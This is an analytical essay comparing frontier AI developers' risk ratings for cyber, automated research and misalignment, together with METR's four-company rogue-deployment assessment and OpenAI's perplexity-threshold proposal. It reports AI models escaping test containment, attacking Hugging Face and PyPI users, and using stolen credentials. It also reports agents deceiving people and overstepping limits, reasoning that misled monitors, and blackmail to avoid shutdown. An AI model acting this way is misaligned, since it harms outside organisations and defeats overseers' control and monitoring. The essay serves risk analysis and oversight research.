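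Anthropic's system cards use a separate scale of cyber tiers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic holds that even Mythos 5.2 remains below Tier 2, which requires a model to run cyber operations completely on its own, develop novel attacks and adapt to keep its foothold. Tier 2 resembles OpenAI's second route to Critical but has no equivalent of the first, so the same model could be Critical under OpenAI's framework and below Tier 2 under Anthropic's. The tests have also become less useful for judging models near the threshold. Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated one exploit benchmark, ExploitBench. It solves 341 of 869 problems on another, ExploitGym, but some of those problems have no solution.

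The formal cyber findings do not cluster in time, and the wording would prevent a verdict even if they did. The decisions about access are closer together. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about two months after OpenAI's High designation and about five months before OpenAI's Critical one. Both gaps roughly fit the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he thinks only a few months often separate the leading American developers, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

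### Anthropic's finding on automated research

Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its research staff, so its automated-research threshold currently depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling for the threshold to apply, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.

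Anthropic declared this threshold met in an unusual place, the registration statement for its share sale. In the first version, filed on 26 October 2026, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment of 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the registration statement again to say that it had determined that the threshold was met. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) covers that amendment mainly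 for its price range, $70 to $78 a share.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It said it was still assessing the data.

The best-known figure for the acceleration, about 1.9, is METR's own estimate from Anthropic's data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 staff. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, in a passage quoted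 in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

Several other figures were circulating by then, and they are easy to confuse:

| Whose figure | What it covers | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Models up to 15 July | Less than 2 |
| METR, calculated from Anthropic's private version of that report | The same | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 card | About six weeks before METR's report | At least 1.5 |
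| METR, November assessment | Growth since October 2025, including internal models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, apparently, in the Mythos 5.2 card | Published 9 November | 1.88 |

The factor calculated for July is higher than the one for October, although METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing. Choices of method evidently matter at least as much as a few months of progress. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The drop to 1.4 could mean that rivals are speeding up less than Anthropic, or that they have strong unreleased models that METR could not include.

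Anthropic's data is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Only the scores from internal models rule out that explanation. Anthropic switched to describing a "change of slope" in the Mythos 5.2 card. An outsider with only published scores could easily have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, and would be just as likely to miss one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

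The factor of 1.9 is also a comparison with past progress, which is not quite what the policy asks for. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the old pace was 10 points a year, the new one is 19, and AI supplies 80% of the extra 9 points, then Anthropic would have made 11.8 points a year without AI. The new pace is about 1.6 times that. This reading of the 80% may be too literal, but it shows how the same evidence can fall just under the policy's threshold when compared with past progress and well under it when compared with progress without AI.

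### Had the threshold already been met?

Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 itself should have counted. The card's estimate of 1.88 has a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and the factor was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the trend. He argues that nobody can confidently claim to be below a threshold of 2. He adds that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model, and he calls it plausible that Anthropic weakened the final model to stay under the threshold. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and developers change models before release for many reasons.

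His statistical point is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's best guess was that the model fell short, which is reasonable given those numbers. But Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed the relevant threshold. By that standard, Mythos 5.2 would qualify too. Anthropic seems to have moved from asking whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold to asking whether the model more likely than not has, at least for individual models.

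The two November statements are nonetheless compatible, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The disagreement about July matters much more to the timeline than the argument over Mythos 5.2, which moves the date by one day. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy.

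Even with an outside team examining its internal data, one developer's crossing of one threshold can only be dated to a 118-day window, from 15 July to 10 November. That window is longer than the 71-day spread among three developers in biology.

In its spring review of the February finding on automated research, METR warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation, which is how Anthropic later met the threshold. METR still accepted the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6, but it relied on evidence that arrived after the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative.

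Staff surveys have been a poor guide in other ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain then observed. The reported gain was about 4 times, so doubling progress would take a gain of about 40 times. By November, employees using the most capable internal model were reporting that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while METR already put the acceleration near 2 times. Self-reports from informal polls aren't precise enough to refute the earlier estimate, but anyone who had used it to predict when progress would double would have expected a considerably later date.

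Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the forecasts for future models on which Anthropic's determination depends. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promised a further report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

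### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on automated research

In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High for AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the company's Critical levels for AI research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a goal rather than a finding that it has reached a threshold.

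Only Anthropic, then, has declared a comparable threshold met. How far ahead this puts it depends on which company's definition one uses. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. If Anthropic's employees are even roughly right about their productivity, Anthropic may have passed that level months before it declared its own threshold met. OpenAI's Critical level is much further off. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company could work at four times its old pace, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, and remain below Critical.

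METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's threshold, as currently worded, is easier to meet because it requires the full automation of only one team, but Anthropic's finding about the pace of progress doesn't show whether the company has met it. Anthropic might therefore be past OpenAI's High threshold, exactly at its own and short of Google DeepMind's in the same month.

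There is no cluster of declared crossings in this domain, but several developers could have crossed at around the same time without declaring it. Outsiders will probably find it harder to date such crossings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

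### Misalignment

The five developers measure different things here. Google DeepMind tests whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control, and in February 2026 found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. xAI set a limit on how often Grok 4 may lie in a standard test of honesty under pressure. OpenAI studies related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, but it has no High or Critical level for misalignment because misalignment is not one of its Tracked Categories. Meta's 2025 policy covers weapons and cyberattacks.

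Anthropic's increase in its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 therefore has no equivalent at other developers. Anthropic had already written in its April assessment of Mythos Preview that it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, and that errors it had found reflected a standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic acknowledged stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than before, but did not consider them strong enough to overturn the case for "low".

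## What makes ratings move together or apart

A rise in Anthropic's rating is evidence about its rivals only if their models are about as capable as Anthropic's and their safeguards, internal use of the models and standards for judging risk are also similar. The leading models are close in capability, but the developers differ a good deal more in the other three respects.

### How close the models are

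OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for a third as long, according to Epoch AI, which compiles the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024. The median model has held the lead for about seven weeks.

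A developer's lead can last longer than seven weeks, though, because developers often break records set by their own models. OpenAI made four of the first five models on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

Between 19 February and 16 April 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each released a model that Epoch AI scored between 155.1 and 156.6. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 1.5-point spread equals less than six weeks of progress at that rate. The uncertainty interval around each score is more than ten points wide, so the order of the four is nearly meaningless.

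Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI tracks their lag on its general index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for cyber ability. Two government bodies have made estimates of their own. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and a rival from DeepSeek in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

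| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2, matched to GPT-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

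These figures are rough. Epoch AI reported a four-month lag and a gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of nearly seven months.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models from most of 2025. AISI cautions that the result covers only cyber ability and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. Its later joint test with CAISI supports that caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading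 American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

These jumps came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest it has seen. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated end-to-end attacks, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. This is good evidence that rivals can make similar advances at nearly the same time. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5.

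### The testing incidents of 2026

An event that makes one developer doubt its safeguards may make its rivals doubt theirs. In the summer of 2026, several developers' models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, and in most of these cases the models reached real systems outside the test.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, became public first. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes it. OpenAI was testing models in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which relayed software packages into the environment, and moved from there to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face and took the test answers from its production database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and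 had begun to contain it before OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In what Anthropic later judged the worst of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

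| Developer | Whose test environment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Models broke containment and attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | Models used an open connection to attack real organisations |
| Meta | Irregular's | Muse Spark 1.1 used an open connection and exploited a weakness at an unnamed company |
| OpenAI | Irregular's | Models reached the internet and compromised outside organisations |
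| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's | Agents with permitted internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Moonshot AI | Frontier Security's | Kimi K3 fetched the answers from GitHub, which the network settings had left reachable |

Irregular, a security-testing company that works for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was involved in three of the six cases. Those three are weaker evidence of a fault common to the models, because a problem in Irregular's setup gave three developers' models the same opening. Anthropic attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The models' use of the opening is still informative, but three separate containment failures would have been more worrying.

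The shared contractor can also lower risk for several developers at once. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

Only Anthropic's rating is on record as rising after the incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic cited them when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August. OpenAI's models arguably did something worse, because they had to defeat their containment, whereas Claude had an open path. But OpenAI's framework has no misalignment rating that such an event could raise, and OpenAI's August finding about Astra concerned only capability.

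### Why equally capable models can get different ratings

Open-weight developers have fewer safeguards to choose from. According to AISI, a developer that has published its weights can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with exploits or attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts small gaps in capability with large ones in safety.

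This could even lead a developer with less capable models to reach "moderate" first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-weight developer trails a closed developer by six months in capability. Suppose also that the open-weight developer's remaining risk becomes moderate at a capability level the closed developer passed nine months before its own remaining risk became moderate. The open-weight developer would then reach "moderate" three months before the closed developer.

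Ratings can also differ because developers use their own models differently. According to Axios, Anthropic's August report describes Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as "heavily" used inside the company for coding, agentic work and generating data. That gives a misaligned model many chances to tamper with code or with the training of its successors. A rival that kept an equally capable model away from such work could justifiably give it a lower rating for sabotage. Outsiders comparing released products would not see the reason for the difference.

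Differently worded thresholds, such as those for cyber attack, push developers' ratings further apart. But even a common wording would leave room for judgement, as Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents shows. On 30 July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described two alignment problems as well as a security failure.

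The later, longer study explains the change. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI incident, after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The company now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

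A more encouraging case also looked worse after further testing. In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because an internal model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When researchers re-ran that transcript, the model kept attacking in most runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. A developer that had stopped investigating in July would have given an honest but much more favourable account of its models.

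Anthropic's rating rose before the company published this harsher reading and has stayed at "low" since. Newer models may be part of the reason. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what their lower rate means for real systems.

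Commercial motives can push a rating up or down. A high rating may worry customers, investors and regulators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it decided whether it had crossed its research threshold. A candid rating may earn trust, or strengthen the case for rules that also bind competitors. Anthropic says it supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of frontier development partly because it is difficult to keep alignment and security ahead of capabilities. None of this is evidence that either motive changed a rating, but a company that wants a quick release could rate a borderline case differently from one that wants industry-wide rules.

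### How publication dates mislead

Reporting schedules can hide the order in which developers reach a given level of risk. Suppose developer A reaches it today and developer B two months later. They publish reports every four months, on unrelated schedules, and each announces the change in its next report, zero to four months after it happens. B can therefore announce up to two months before A, if A waits four months and B doesn't wait, or up to six months after A, if A doesn't wait and B waits four months.

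To find the chance that B announces first, draw a square with sides of four months. A's wait runs along one side and B's along the other, and every point in the square is equally likely. B is first wherever A's wait is more than two months longer than B's. Those points form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 4 − 2 = 2 months, so its share of the square is:

(4 − 2)² / (2 × 4²) = 4/32 = 1/8

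The same square gives a one-in-four chance that the two announcements fall within a month of each other and a one-in-eight chance that B's comes more than four months after A's, though the true gap is always two months. Even if both developers reached the level on the same day, they would announce it more than two months apart a quarter of the time.

A delay between gathering evidence and publishing it can further distort the order of announcements. Anthropic's August report came out 30 days after its evidence cutoff. If A had a one-month delay and B had none, B would announce first with probability (4 − 1)² / (2 × 4²) = 9/32, or about 28%.

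Real schedules aren't independent either, which can make events look more simultaneous than they were. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, so incidents dating back to April came to light within days of the attack on Hugging Face. The case that Anthropic's first search missed dated back to January. Comparisons between developers should therefore use the models each rating covers and its evidence cutoff date, rather than the report's publication date.

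### Three different predictions

The claim that ratings will rise together could mean that developers' capabilities converge, that developers declare comparable thresholds at about the same time, or that their ratings of the remaining danger go up together. Any of these could happen without the others.

The evidence is strongest for convergence in capability, given the near-identical scores of spring 2026 and the two cyber jumps in April. But small gaps aren't necessarily shrinking. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Unreleased models are a more serious problem. If AI is speeding up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere, which is consistent with METR's estimates but not established by them, Anthropic's lead could be growing without affecting public scores. Even a constant lag would matter more as progress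 accelerates, since a two-month lag is about 2.3 points at 14 points a year and 4.7 at twice that pace. An evaluator with access to several developers' best internal models could settle the matter. If two successive rounds of testing showed one developer a year ahead of the rest, as OpenAI once was with GPT-4, the prediction would be wrong.

Declarations have clustered once, in biology in 2025, and there are reasons to expect it to happen again. Developers use some of the same tests and outside evaluators, and a company probably finds it easier to admit to a dangerous capability after a rival has done so. But Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to declare, and only Anthropic has declared one for automated research. Where threshold definitions closely match, the reporting example suggests a fair test of whether developers apply them the same way. With a true lag of two months and a report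 every four, announcements can be at most six months apart. If an outside evaluator found two developers' models within two months of each other in capability, and the developers reported that often but declared the threshold more than six months apart, they would have to be applying it differently, because their schedules could not account for the gap.

Ratings of remaining danger would be most likely to rise together if someone discovered a flaw in a method that many developers rely on. Anthropic may have found one when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would not have flagged the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled them into treating the targets as simulated and the harm as unreal. Any rival with similar monitors has the same reason to worry. Misaligned behaviour isn't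 limited to one company's models either. Anthropic had earlier reported that, in experimental scenarios, models from across the industry would do such things as blackmail a user to avoid being shut down.

The argument against ratings rising together is that a shared flaw would weaken some developers' protection more than others'. A developer that also blocks dangerous actions as they happen would lose less protection than one that only reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour that the reasoning monitor missed. Its rating might stay the same while a less protected rival's rose.

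This prediction could be refuted only if several developers rated the same danger on the same scale and a safeguard they all use was confirmed to have failed. The prediction would be wrong if one developer then raised its rating and the others had not changed theirs after two more reports. Something close to a shared failure happened in the summer of 2026, but only Anthropic had a graded rating that it could change in response.

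## Putting several developers on one scale

Before developers can take precautions together, they need a scale that covers all of them, evidence from the same period, and a rule for whose findings trigger the precautions. METR came closest to gathering the evidence in early 2026, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a possible scale that November. Neither settled the rule, and a bad rule could keep a tier from taking effect even if every developer's tests worked well.

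### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

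METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the joint report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

This design avoids two problems with comparing developers' own reports. METR assessed whole companies rather than released products, so unreleased models were included. It also assessed all four companies over the same four weeks, so none looked safer merely because its last report was older.

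METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this limit meant the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

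METR's evidence on means came partly from six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. When success was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though it varied in quality and was not foolproof.

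### What a joint finding shows about each company

If none of the four companies' agents could have kept a rogue deployment running against a determined shutdown, that upper limit applies to each company, including Meta and Google. But the finding that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment doesn't show which company's agents were most capable of it or whose safeguards were weakest. For example, the joint conclusion could be the same whether a rogue deployment would have lasted an hour at all four companies, or an hour at three and a week at the fourth (invented figures).

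METR left out such differences partly on purpose. It tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices. The choices seem reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but a common tier would require the comparisons METR avoided.

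A more serious problem is that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public finding out. If the company with the worst private report had withdrawn, METR could still have published an accurate and fairly reassuring report on the others, and readers would have no way to tell.

The evidence was also uneven. A METR researcher had worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, and METR included some of the results. METR may therefore have known less about the other three companies' monitoring.

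Even so, METR's conclusion suggests how a common scale might work. It describes the danger in terms of what a rogue deployment could withstand, so it concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. The ratings in this table are illustrative and are not METR's.

| What a company's agents could do despite its safeguards | METR's finding for February and March 2026 | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
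| Start a small rogue deployment | Plausible | Low |
| Hide a large one from an active investigation | Beyond them | Moderate |
| Keep a large one running against a high-priority shutdown | Beyond them | Above moderate: work must stop |

On this scale, at least one of the four companies would have rated "low" in early 2026. Anthropic rated its own sabotage risk "very low" that February, so it might have had to accept a higher rating or argue that the first step belongs lower. The scale also doesn't measure how often agents would attempt any of this, and a company whose agents almost never misbehave might deserve a lower rating. Misuse would need its own scale, perhaps based on how much skill and money an attacker would need to get dangerous help despite the filters.

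METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A second round using the same steps could show whether the companies had moved up the scale, even if METR again declined to rank them.

### The Altman and Brockman proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a scale based on capability. Under the principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and these could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Developers should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

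Altman and Brockman wrote that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had outlined the idea on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. One condition he suggested was developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

Evaluators could check whether present monitors still suffice by running METR's test on every developer's models. METR measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. If a later model could do hard tasks without writing its reasoning down, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have little to examine.

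Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. They call it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a perplexity threshold is a capability threshold like those in the developers' existing policies, except that every developer would share it. It would not measure how much danger remains after safeguards, and a condition about monitoring would reveal little about how well a developer protects its model's weights.

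The proposal is also far from complete. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman acknowledged much of this in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), where he called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot.

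### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically short words or parts of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

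perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

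OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki reported the scores below on text that OpenAI keeps out of training. The last column follows from his figures if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
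| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki associates these small differences with large changes in ability. He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz questions how much the score explains even in hindsight, since prediction and mathematics improved together at a time when nearly everything about the models was improving.

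One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that it is available early. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore apply before anyone uses the finished model, whereas a risk report may come months later.

Measuring loss would also capture gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model's loss still shows how good it is.

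### Why developers' scores are hard to compare

Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same text yields different numbers of tokens. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that this alone can give equally capable models very different scores.

Two models can predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well and still have different log-perplexities because their tokenisers differ. If the negative log-probabilities add up to 200 for each model, one that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 200/250 = 0.80, and one that splits it into 200 tokens has a log-perplexity of 200/200 = 1.00. That 0.20 gap is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models in which OpenAI began to see transformative capabilities. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could switch to longer tokens,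 which would worsen its model's score without making the model less capable.

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens fixes this, and both models then score 200/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes that developers might need this measure. He reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use its test text, which Suleyman called a special case.

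Developers using bits per byte would still have to choose a test text. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. A rival that trained on less code could score worse on this test while knowing more biology, which matters more for weapons. If the developers published a common test text, models would probably train on it, and their scores would improve through memorisation. If one developer kept the text secret, its rivals would have to trust that developer to run the test. An outside evaluator could hold the text and test everyone's models, but each developer would have to give that evaluator access to its newly pretrained models.

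Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains after pretraining. Developers then train their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, and let them reason at length before they reply. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including reasoning models.

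That flat stretch may partly reflect OpenAI's change of tokeniser at GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for it. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token, so an uncorrected graph would understate progress. Even a single developer's scores are comparable over time only if it keeps the tokeniser and test text the same or adjusts for changes.

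Pachocki himself lists four challenges for the measure. Developers are hard to compare, later training is left out, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If that floor were 0.60 (an invented figure), a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger gains in ability.

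Rivals have been interested but cautious. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to mitigate them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

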